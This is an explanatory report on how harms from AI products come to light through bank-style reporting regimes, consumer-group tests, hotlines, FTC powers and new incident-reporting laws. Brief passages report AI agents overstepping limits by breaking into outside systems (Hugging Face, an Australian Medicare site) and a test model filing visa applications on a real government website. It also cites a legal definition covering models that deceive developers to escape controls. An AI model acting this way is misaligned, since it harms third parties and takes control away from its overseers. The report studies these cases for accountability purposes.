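Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $2,000 fee would raise the cost of a report to $2,100. Even if the fine stayed at $1 million, the expected penalty for ignoring a barely suspicious payment would be $1,000, so the bank would stop reporting those 10,000 payments.

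The example depends on the police choosing reports at random. If the bank marked its 100 most suspicious reports and the police trusted the marks, they could find 50 crimes no matter how many other reports arrived. Excess reports do the most damage when the bank's judgement about each payment doesn't reach the investigator. A good search term, or a score that reflects the bank's actual suspicion, can preserve some of that judgement.

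### Do banks cry wolf?

Takáts found the evidence consistent with the model. US financial firms must also file a related type of report on cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not the transactions look suspicious. Firms filed 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2025. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had accessed only a small percentage of such reports. The government set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold, about $72,880 in 2023, would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90 percent in each year since 2014.

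Unread reports may still prove useful. The police in the example choose reports at random, but real investigators often start with a suspect and search for the name, so a larger database can be better for them. The IRS found that in nearly half of the investigations it opened, the main subject had a cash report of less than $20,000, which the higher threshold would have eliminated. This figure does not show how often the report made a difference to the case.

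The best evidence against the model comes from Italy. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected banks and other banks. Inspections led to more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so pressure on banks does not have to produce low-quality ones.

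The Italian result and Takáts's model can both be right. In the model, banks are fined only for failing to report, but an inspector can see how a bank decides what to report and can criticise useless reports too.

Recent American figures do not clearly show whether fines make banks report more. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, yet suspicious activity reports rose by only about 2 percent that year. Banks may not respond much to fines, or they may already have been reporting almost everything they could. The cost of reporting is not trivial, and in 2018 reporting requirements accounted for an average of 28 percent of the cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at 11 banks that GAO studied.

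### A warning for AI incident duties

A law that fined AI developers for every incident they failed to report, but did not penalize useless reports, would repeat the mistake with worse effects. A bank usually needs an analyst to review an alert and explain it. A developer could have a model scan conversations and write the reports, which would bring c close to zero. The formula implies that the developer would then report almost anything that might be an incident.

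OpenAI's estimate of users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania implied about 560,000 people a week. If the company had to report each of them every week, it would file 29 million reports a year, about six times the number of suspicious activity reports filed by the entire US financial system. Three reports about a new kind of failure would be very hard to find among them. The reports would also put intimate conversations into a government database.

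Lawmakers could instead define the event that triggers a report, as NHTSA does when it requires reports of certain crashes. Companies would then not be tempted to report mere suspicions, but a fixed threshold can become outdated, as the one for cash reports has after 50 years without revision. A threshold for AI incidents would need regular review because the products and the number of users change quickly.

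The fields on the form would matter just as much. Financial investigators can handle millions of reports because they can search them by a person's name or an account number. Someone investigating an AI failure would need to search by details that complaint forms leave out, such as the model version. An agency could start with a few standard terms, as FinCEN did for deepfakes, and add others as new failures appear. It should also tell companies which of their reports were useful. US banks seldom get this feedback.

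### How banks share what they know

Since each bank sees only part of a fraud, sharing information between banks can reveal more than extra reports from one bank. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from liability when they voluntarily share certain information with each other about suspected crime. On 12 June 2026 FinCEN published a fact sheet clarifying when institutions may share information about fraud and confirming that they may do so in real time, according to Orrick's *FinCEN issues updated guidance for financial institutions* (2026). Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026) notes that this information can include surveillance video.

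If Ruth's bank acted quickly, it could use this protection to warn the receiving bank about the account, and the two banks could compare what they knew before the criminal moved the money again. They still could not reveal that either had filed a suspicious activity report. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* stresses that the fact sheet left the law unchanged. That may explain why the Bank Policy Institute, a bank trade group, welcomed the guidance but still wants Congress to write the protection into law, as Pape (2026) reports in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*.

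Sharing was already growing before the fact sheet:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions registered to share | more than 6,100 | more than 7,200 |
| Institutions that mentioned sharing in a suspicious activity report | 1,693 | about 1,690 |
| Suspicious activity reports that mentioned sharing | 48,223 | about 65,480 |

The 2024 figures come from FinCEN (2025). Reports that mentioned sharing rose by more than a third, although the number of institutions that filed them hardly changed. Fewer than a quarter of the registered institutions mentioned sharing at all, and their reports made up about 1.4 percent of the total. Some institutions may share without mentioning it, and the figures do not measure how much fraud the sharing prevented.

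Investigators can ask banks about suspects under a companion rule, section 314(a). An agency gives FinCEN the name of someone it reasonably suspects of terrorism or money laundering, and FinCEN asks financial institutions whether they have dealt with that person. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 suspects to nearly 14,000 institutions and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per suspect. An agency can therefore use one request to find records that no single bank would have thought significant.

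The Global Signal Exchange extends sharing beyond banks and across borders. Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation, a non-profit that studies internet addresses, announced it in 2024. Participants contribute signs of fraud, such as the addresses of scam websites, so that others can block them. This works for details that criminals reuse. If the text to Ruth had linked to a fake bank website, another victim's report might have led a participant to block the site in time. The exchange would help less with her assistant's wrong answer, which has no address to block. The number of signals in the exchange is also a poor measure of its effect, because many may be duplicates or arrive after the scammers have moved on.

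### Who pays when a customer is tricked

Permission to share information does not give a bank much reason to act, particularly the bank that receives the stolen money and loses nothing. Several countries have tried to change this by making companies bear some of the loss. The table shows how their approaches would apply to Ruth, who was tricked into making the payment herself.

| Country | Who bears the loss | Would Ruth get her money back? |
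|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually the customer, if she authorised the payment | Probably not |
| United Kingdom | The sending and receiving firms, half each, up to £85,000 per claim | Probably |
| Australia | Companies that failed in their duties to prevent scams | Only if a company had failed in a duty |
| Singapore | A bank or phone company that failed in a specified duty, for certain phishing scams | No, because she authorised the payment |

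Britain's rule has covered domestic bank transfers since October 2024, with exceptions, including for customers who were grossly negligent. Because the receiving firm pays half the bill, it has a direct reason to look for new accounts that collect money from many strangers.

The British rule clearly helps victims. According to early figures from the Payment Systems Regulator, firms returned close to 90 percent of eligible losses. The rule's effect on crime is less clear. UK Finance, the banking trade body, recorded fewer cases of this kind of fraud in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose by about 12 percent. The rule may have prevented some frauds while criminals concentrated on larger ones, or both changes may be unrelated to the rule.

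Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, covers more of the route a scam takes. The government can apply it to banks, phone companies and digital platforms, which must then take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams and must pass useful intelligence to the regulator. The detailed duties depend on codes for each industry. Reported scam losses in Australia had already fallen by about a quarter in 2024, so the law cannot explain that drop.

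Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework began in December 2024 and is much narrower. It covers scams in which a criminal uses a fake website or message to trick someone into giving away their login details, then takes their money. The bank pays if it failed in its duties, which include sending alerts about transactions. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. These scams are only part of the national total, so that total is a poor measure of whether the framework works.

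These rules also affect what anyone would learn about a faulty AI assistant. A British bank generally has to repay Ruth regardless of what caused her mistake. Her claim gives the bank a financial reason to find out that its assistant had called the message genuine, but the bank does not need to tell anyone else. In Australia, the assistant's answer could help show that the bank had failed in its duties. A dispute might then reveal the chat log, but the bank would have a reason to resist handing it over.

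### A common format for incidents

A bank's faulty AI agent or assistant fits better in an operational incident report. Financial firms already have to report serious operational incidents, such as system failures and cyberattacks, to their regulators, but the forms differ between countries. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a common format called the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It defines standard machine-readable fields and lets a firm send a first report quickly, then add the cause and consequences later. National authorities can decide whether to adopt it and which optional fields to require.

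The format could cover a payment agent that sends money to the wrong accounts, even if nobody has committed a crime. If agents at banks in several countries began making the same mistake after one developer updated its model, regulators that shared reports in this format could notice the common supplier, provided the banks had recorded which model they were using. However, the format does not measure fraud against customers or create any new duty to report.

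## Consumer groups, hotlines and their tests

Banks and agencies usually learn about a faulty AI product after it has affected someone. A consumer group can look for faults before then by using the product as a customer would and recording what happens. For example, a group could open an account at the bank used by Ruth, the invented customer. It could then show the bank's assistant 50 known scam messages and 50 genuine ones, and count the wrong answers.

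A test supplies most of what complaint forms leave out. The tester has the date, the settings, the exact question and the full answer. They also know how many times they asked, so they can calculate a failure rate, but only for the questions they chose. The test would not show how many of the bank's customers ask about scam messages or lose money by trusting the reply.

Testers also have to guess what might go wrong. Few would have thought to spend an hour asking ChatGPT whether they were hallucinating, as the user in Washington State did before complaining to the FTC. Testers can therefore use complaints to choose what to test, and then check whether a handful of complaints describe a repeatable fault.

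### How a group tests a chatbot

In September 2025, the British consumer group Which? published its method for testing six AI tools. Laughlin explains in *Can you trust AI?* that researchers asked the tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. They recorded every reply and used a clean browser each time so that earlier searches could not influence the answers. Experts, including staff from the group's money and legal helplines, then marked the replies for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility.

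Some questions contained a deliberate mistake. One asked how to invest a £25,000 annual Isa allowance, when the real limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

Which? seems to have marked only one answer from each tool per question. Six tools and 40 questions would give 240 answers, but the experts marked 228 because Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did not appear for 12 questions. Marking one answer is a weakness because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, a single attempt will miss the problem 90 percent of the time. Ten attempts will miss it 35 percent of the time, and 30 attempts will miss it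 4 percent of the time.

To find some faults, the tester also has to pose as a particular kind of user, such as a child. Finally, the group asks the companies to respond. The full conversations are much more useful to a developer than a summary of the findings.

### A teddy bear that explained matches

In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, published tests of AI toys. According to Briefly's *trouble in toyland*, PIRG chose four toys but could test only three, because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. One of the three, a teddy bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, used OpenAI's technology. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that Kumma explained how to find and light matches and, when researchers prompted it, talked in depth about sex.

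OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day for breaking its rules. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. About a month later the bear was on sale again. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG retested it and found that it no longer gave instructions for lighting matches or discussed sexual kinks. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, so outsiders can't tell which company fixed the bear.

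This is a clearer success than any of the agency cases. PIRG had the conversations before OpenAI acted, recognised the danger and got a change it could check. It needed no legal powers because OpenAI could cut off the toy maker. But PIRG had tested very few toys, and CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) quotes its co-author R.J. Cross calling the removal of one product "far from a systemic fix".

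### ChatGPT and three invented teenagers

In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. Their themes were mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to the group's *Fake friend* (2025). Researchers followed 20 prompts written in advance and recorded conversations lasting up to two hours.

ChatGPT usually warned against risky behaviour but then gave detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The Associated Press, which wrote the story, reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. The study's researchers repeated their questions on a larger scale and classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous.

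The group had criticised ChatGPT for having no parental controls, and OpenAI introduced some in September 2025. However, Adam Raine's parents had sued the company in August, so the test's influence is unproven. OpenAI has since replaced its models several times, so the 2025 test can't show how ChatGPT would answer a 13-year-old now.

### Counting Grok's images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate studied Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, using images it had already made for users rather than writing its own prompts. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million made between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

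Each image in the sample represents about 231 in the full collection, so the group estimated that Grok had made 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,300 of children. Because only 101 sampled images appeared to show children, sampling error alone could put the true number of those images between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Classification mistakes would add to that uncertainty.

The New York Times (2026) separately analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. It used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder reports an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The two studies counted different things, but both found very large numbers of sexualised images.

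Neither total is a count of victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the campaign group did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented.

Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The group's findings include a check it made on 15 January, so its estimate was published too late to have prompted either change. The check was still useful because it found that 29 of the 101 images of children were publicly available on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that images remained available at their direct web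 addresses even after X removed the posts.

### Money questions and news

Which? tested money advice again in 2026, putting 15 questions to the free versions of five AI tools. Gemini scored highest overall, at 68 percent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity tied for lowest at 60 percent. ChatGPT invented a savings product and directed users to a pensions service that no longer exists. Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

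These errors resemble those of 2025 but don't show whether the tools had improved, because Which? asked different questions. To check whether a particular fault remained, Which? would have to repeat the question that exposed it. Perplexity had come first in 2025.

Public broadcasters have come closer to a repeated test. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an October 2025 report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), describes how 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The assistants misrepresented the news in 45 percent of their answers, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. Serious problems with sources appeared in 31 percent of answers, and major inaccuracies appeared in 20 percent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems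 in 76 percent of its answers.

The study followed a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025. Results had improved somewhat since then, but error rates remained high. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, so it would help if people without that interest graded a sample of the answers. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would make it much easier to see whether an old fault persisted in a new model.

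### The developers' objections

Google objected that the 15 queries in the 2026 Which? test were not a representative sample. That is a fair criticism of the ranking, because Gemini's eight-point lead over ChatGPT could disappear with different questions. But one example, such as the invented savings product, is enough to prove that a tool can make a mistake.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given different results in the company's own tests with search switched on. Laughlin had already noted that users often have to switch on such options themselves. People who don't know about a setting that prevents errors are the most likely to be misled.

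Companies also point out that their products have since changed. OpenAI mentioned GPT-5 in its response to the 2025 test and GPT-5.5 in its response to the 2026 one. Developers replace models faster than consumer groups publish reports, but a newer model may still have the same fault. PIRG found out whether Kumma's had been fixed by testing the bear again.

The complaint about unrealistic prompts applies most to the invented teenagers. Researchers chose questions in order to get dangerous answers, so the share of answers that were dangerous, "more than half", doesn't estimate how often teenagers' everyday conversations go wrong. Imran Ahmed, who runs the campaign group, explained that "we wanted to test the guardrails". That is a good reason to use difficult prompts, since a child may also persist after a refusal.

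A consumer group that wants headlines can still publish only the worst answers it gets. To avoid suspicion of this, it could choose its questions in advance and release every answer. The table shows which conclusions from the five sets of tests hold despite these objections.

| Test | Well supported | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| PIRG on AI toys | Kumma gave dangerous answers and later stopped giving the ones PIRG retested | How common such faults are in AI toys |
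| Center for Countering Digital Hate on ChatGPT | Safeguards failed repeatedly for users posing as 13-year-olds | How often real teenagers get such answers, or how newer models behave |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate on Grok | Grok made sexualised images on a huge scale, some apparently of children | How many showed real people without their consent |
| Which? on advice | Named tools gave specific wrong answers | Which tool is best |
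| EBU on news | All four assistants had serious problems across countries and languages | Whether independent markers would find the same error rates |

### What a hotline saw in 2023

Consumer groups can't test whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material, because making such an image is a crime. The British government has announced plans to let designated organisations test AI models for this. In the meantime, much of the evidence comes from hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that takes reports from the public and searches for illegal images.

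IWF analysts saw their first AI-generated abuse images in the spring of 2023. On 18 July the IWF (2023) warned the prime minister about them. Over five weeks it had investigated 29 reports of web pages with suspected AI images and confirmed seven. The number was small, but staff recognised a new kind of material and found a manual written to help offenders.

IWF analysts then studied one dark web forum whose users were unlikely to report anything. According to IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*, people had shared 11,108 AI images there in a single month, and the analysts judged that 2,978 of them broke British law. If they had relied on reports alone, they would have badly underestimated the problem.

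Britain has since made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce such material. The IWF had campaigned for action and may have influenced the law, although others wanted the change too. A hotline has less influence over the images themselves when offenders generate them with open-source models on their own computers.

### When a count rises

The IWF's later figures show how much a trend can depend on the unit counted. The approximate 2024 numbers in the table are calculated from the two-year total and the 2025 figures in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The 2026 figure comes from *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

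| AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | n/a |
| Images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 | n/a |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | n/a |
| Still images only | about 7,000 | about 4,600 | 6,310 |

In 2025 the number of reports rose by 154 percent, while images and videos together rose by only about 14 percent and still images fell by about a third. The October 2026 headline that the IWF had found more AI images in six months than in all of 2025 was accurate, but 2025 was a low year for still images. Even so, the pace in 2026 was nearly double that of 2024.

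The IWF warns that its video count depends partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports. New open-source video models came out in 2025, and analysts believe some offenders switched from still images to video. The rise from 13 videos to 3,443 is too large to dismiss, but nobody can say precisely how much of it comes from more videos and how much from more searching.

Changes in the law can have a similar effect. In the United States, companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Congress added child sex trafficking to that duty in 2024. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), online platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the new law and considers the higher figure more realistic, because companies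 had been underreporting before.

### A million reports from Amazon

The CyberTipline's AI figures were wrong in the opposite direction. In September 2025, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) said AI-related reports had "soared" from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times had published a higher figure, 485,000, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet.

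Amazon had filed about 380,000 of those reports, and none of them concerned an AI-generated image. The company had scanned pictures from the public web before training its AI models on them, and reported each one that seemed to match a known abuse image. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had wondered for months what the number meant. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for AI-generated images, for users' requests and for images found in training data. The reason for Amazon's number became public only in January 2026, through a Bloomberg investigation.

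Most of the reports were also wrong. Amazon had used a loose matching standard to avoid missing anything. When its staff reviewed all 1,098,047 training-data reports from 2025, they confirmed 4,376, or about one in 250, and Amazon retracted the rest. A bank that reports every slightly unusual payment creates the same problem, but software let Amazon do it with far less effort.

NCMEC first gave its 2025 total as 1.5 million AI-related reports. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives more than 400,000 and divides them as follows:

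| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abuse material found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000+ |
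| AI's role unclear | 200,000+ |

AI's role was therefore unclear in about half of the remaining reports. The total was still about six times the 67,000 reports of 2024, but that comparison may also be unreliable. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if it ticked the same box on those, they made up almost half of that year's AI total.

Companies can also omit the AI label from AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000. The CyberTipline thus had the AI label on too many reports but on too few AI-generated files. As with the FBI's AI label, a better form would include a question about what part AI played.

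NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was modernising its reporting system but that companies decide how much to disclose. Amazon's reports had included neither the suspect file nor its digital fingerprint. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place, including xAI (which makes Grok), Amazon's AI division and the company behind Character.AI. NCMEC notifies companies that repeatedly file poor reports. By early 2026 it had seen significant improvement from Amazon and xAI, although both had also received a lot of bad publicity.

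### Formal complaints to the FTC

Advocacy groups also take their evidence to agencies. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate the company and stop further commercial releases of the model. The FTC did not stop the releases, but in July 2023 news organisations reported that it had opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a long list of questions, including some about false statements its products made about people.

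The complaint may have helped start that investigation, but the FTC had other reasons to act. A bug in ChatGPT had exposed some users' data in March, and the agency asked about that too.

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and state authorities to investigate Character.AI and Meta for hosting chatbots that posed as therapists. In September the FTC ordered seven companies, including those two, to explain how they assessed the risks that AI companions pose to children. By then Raine's parents had sued OpenAI, and Reuters had published Meta's internal rules on how its chatbots could talk to children. The groups filed their complaint before either event, but that doesn't prove the complaint led to the FTC's orders.

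An FTC inquiry followed each of these complaints, but none is known to have followed the Utah mother's. An organisation can collect examples, identify the laws a company may have broken and publicise its complaint, but the FTC still has no general duty to answer. Neither inquiry is known to have led to a fix for a particular fault as quickly or as clearly as PIRG's test of the teddy bear did.

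## Legal powers to ask, to be told and to order changes

OpenAI cut off the maker of the dangerous teddy bear without a legal order, but agencies can't count on companies to act voluntarily. When a company withholds its records or doesn't correct a fault, an agency may need the power to demand information or order a fix. Other laws require companies to report incidents without being asked, or require an agency to respond to people who complain.

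### The power to ask

The FTC can compel companies to give it information in two ways, both enforceable in court. When it suspects a breach of consumer law, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena and can cover documents, written answers and testimony. For a market study, it can use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to answer questions without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing.

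Either power could make up for a shortage of complaints to an agency. Tesla held about 22 times as many reports of sudden braking as NHTSA did, and OpenAI may also have received far more complaints about ChatGPT than the FTC has.

In 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a demand for information that, according to the law firm FKKS, asked to what extent the company had received complaints about specific cases in which its models caused certain harms. The harms were those OpenAI had listed as "safety challenges" when it released GPT-4, so a complaint about a new kind of harm could fall outside the question. The FTC also requested advertisements, details of safety testing and any research on what consumers understood about the products. OpenAI's answers are not public, and the FTC is not known to have brought a case or published findings as a result.

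In September 2025, the FTC used section 6(b) to order seven companies to explain how they test AI companions for harm before release and monitor them for it afterward. About seven weeks later, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. It cited news reports as well as questions from regulators, so the FTC deserves at most part of the credit.

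Market studies tend to be slow. The FTC ordered social media companies to provide information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took about a year. No report on AI companions is known to have appeared by early December 2026, almost 15 months after the FTC ordered companies to provide information about them.

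The FTC's latest investigation covers more companies. The agency opened it in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On 14 October, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The investigation also covers METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). It has not yet led to any known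 charges or findings.

News coverage links this investigation to the incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. The companies had disclosed many of these incidents themselves, and there is no sign that the FTC began investigating because of a pattern in the complaints it receives. The FTC could still learn about ordinary consumer harm if its demands cover users' complaints to the companies, as the 2023 demand did, but the coverage does not mention such a request.

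### The duty to be told

An agency can send a demand only once it knows of a possible problem. Reporting duties are meant to alert it, but no US law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people about certain leaks of personal data. Neither rule would apply if a chatbot told someone to stop taking medication.

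Without a clear duty to report AI failures, companies choose when to disclose them and to whom. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government website containing Medicare statistics, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised.

Several newer laws do require reports about AI incidents:

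| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that provides the system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or disrupted infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
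| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Illinois will also introduce a 72-hour deadline at the beginning of 2027.

The late dates for high-risk systems come from an amendment that took effect in July 2026, described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to uses that the AI Act lists, such as credit scoring and hiring, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A bank or employer that finds a serious incident in a high-risk system will have to tell the provider as well as the authority, so the information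 could reach a company able to fix the fault.

The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused. Signatories have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They also agree to look for incidents in outside sources such as police reports, news stories and social media, and to make it easier for users to report them. Complaints made to consumer agencies would be an obvious addition to those sources.

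California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to provide a channel for the public to report a "critical safety incident". A member of the public has to give the date, describe what happened and explain why it qualifies as such an incident. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Which harms fall below the thresholds

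Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. California's definition is much narrower. It covers:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury
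- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta. The next table applies the definitions to the kinds of harm consumers have reported. The answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on these cases.

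| Harm | EU rules for general-purpose models | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot advises someone to stop taking medication, with no known injury | No | No |
| Cleaning instructions cause burning skin | Probably not serious enough | No |
| Delusions lead to weeks in hospital | Probably, if the developer learns of the case and the model's role in it | No |
| A user takes their own life after months of conversations | Probably, if the developer learns of the case and the model's role in it | Probably not |
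| A bank's assistant approves a scam message and a customer loses $6,200 | Probably not | No |
| A caller with a cloned voice obtains $5,400 | Probably not | No |

The state laws cover almost nothing in a consumer agency's files. Losses would reach $1 billion only if about 161,000 customers each lost as much as Ruth, the invented bank customer, and even then they might not count as a single incident. If the mother in Utah had lived in California, she could have used the public channel, but her report would not have met the definition.

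It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report even a break-in by its own AI agents. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did report the hack to the EU AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

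Another California law, SB 243, deals with more ordinary harm. From July 2027, companies that run companion chatbots must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This will give the state a number that only the companies have now, though an annual total won't identify a faulty model version.

A White House task force has also said that AI companies must immediately disclose security incidents and repair any damage, but it named no penalties for companies that fail to do so (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). This came after Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A senior defence official is designing the reporting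 process, an arrangement that makes sense for hacking but is unlikely to suit complaints about medical advice.

### Checking real incidents against the rules

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) checked real incidents against duties like these. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, after excluding categories such as scams, impersonation and deliberate misuse. They used software to search the reports on each incident for keywords suggesting that a company had monitored its product, reported the incident or withdrawn the product. They then compared the results with the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary US framework for managing AI risks.

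Of the 480 incidents, 77.1 percent showed no evidence of the monitoring described in the AI Act. Among incidents to which the Act's reporting rule would apply, 82.9 percent showed no evidence of a formal report. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the other 456.

Mumtaz and colleagues call many of these cases "non-compliant", but this means only that they found no public trace of compliance. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. Reports to regulators are usually confidential, so a news story may not mention them. The researchers acknowledge that companies sometimes find and fix faults before they become public, which makes outside detection look more common than it is.

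Of the incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5 percent at least partly met the monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. This comparison, the researchers' most striking, has a further weakness because they used the way an incident came to light as one of their signs of monitoring. An incident found by a company's own monitoring was therefore likely to score well.

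The study doesn't separate consumer agencies from other outsiders, so it can't show how often the agencies noticed a problem first. It found signs that companies had withdrawn or suspended the product in 57.5 percent of incidents, typically after outside pressure. That figure comes from a keyword search, which could have counted some irrelevant suspensions, but if it is roughly right, publicity often gets a product withdrawn.

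### The duty to answer

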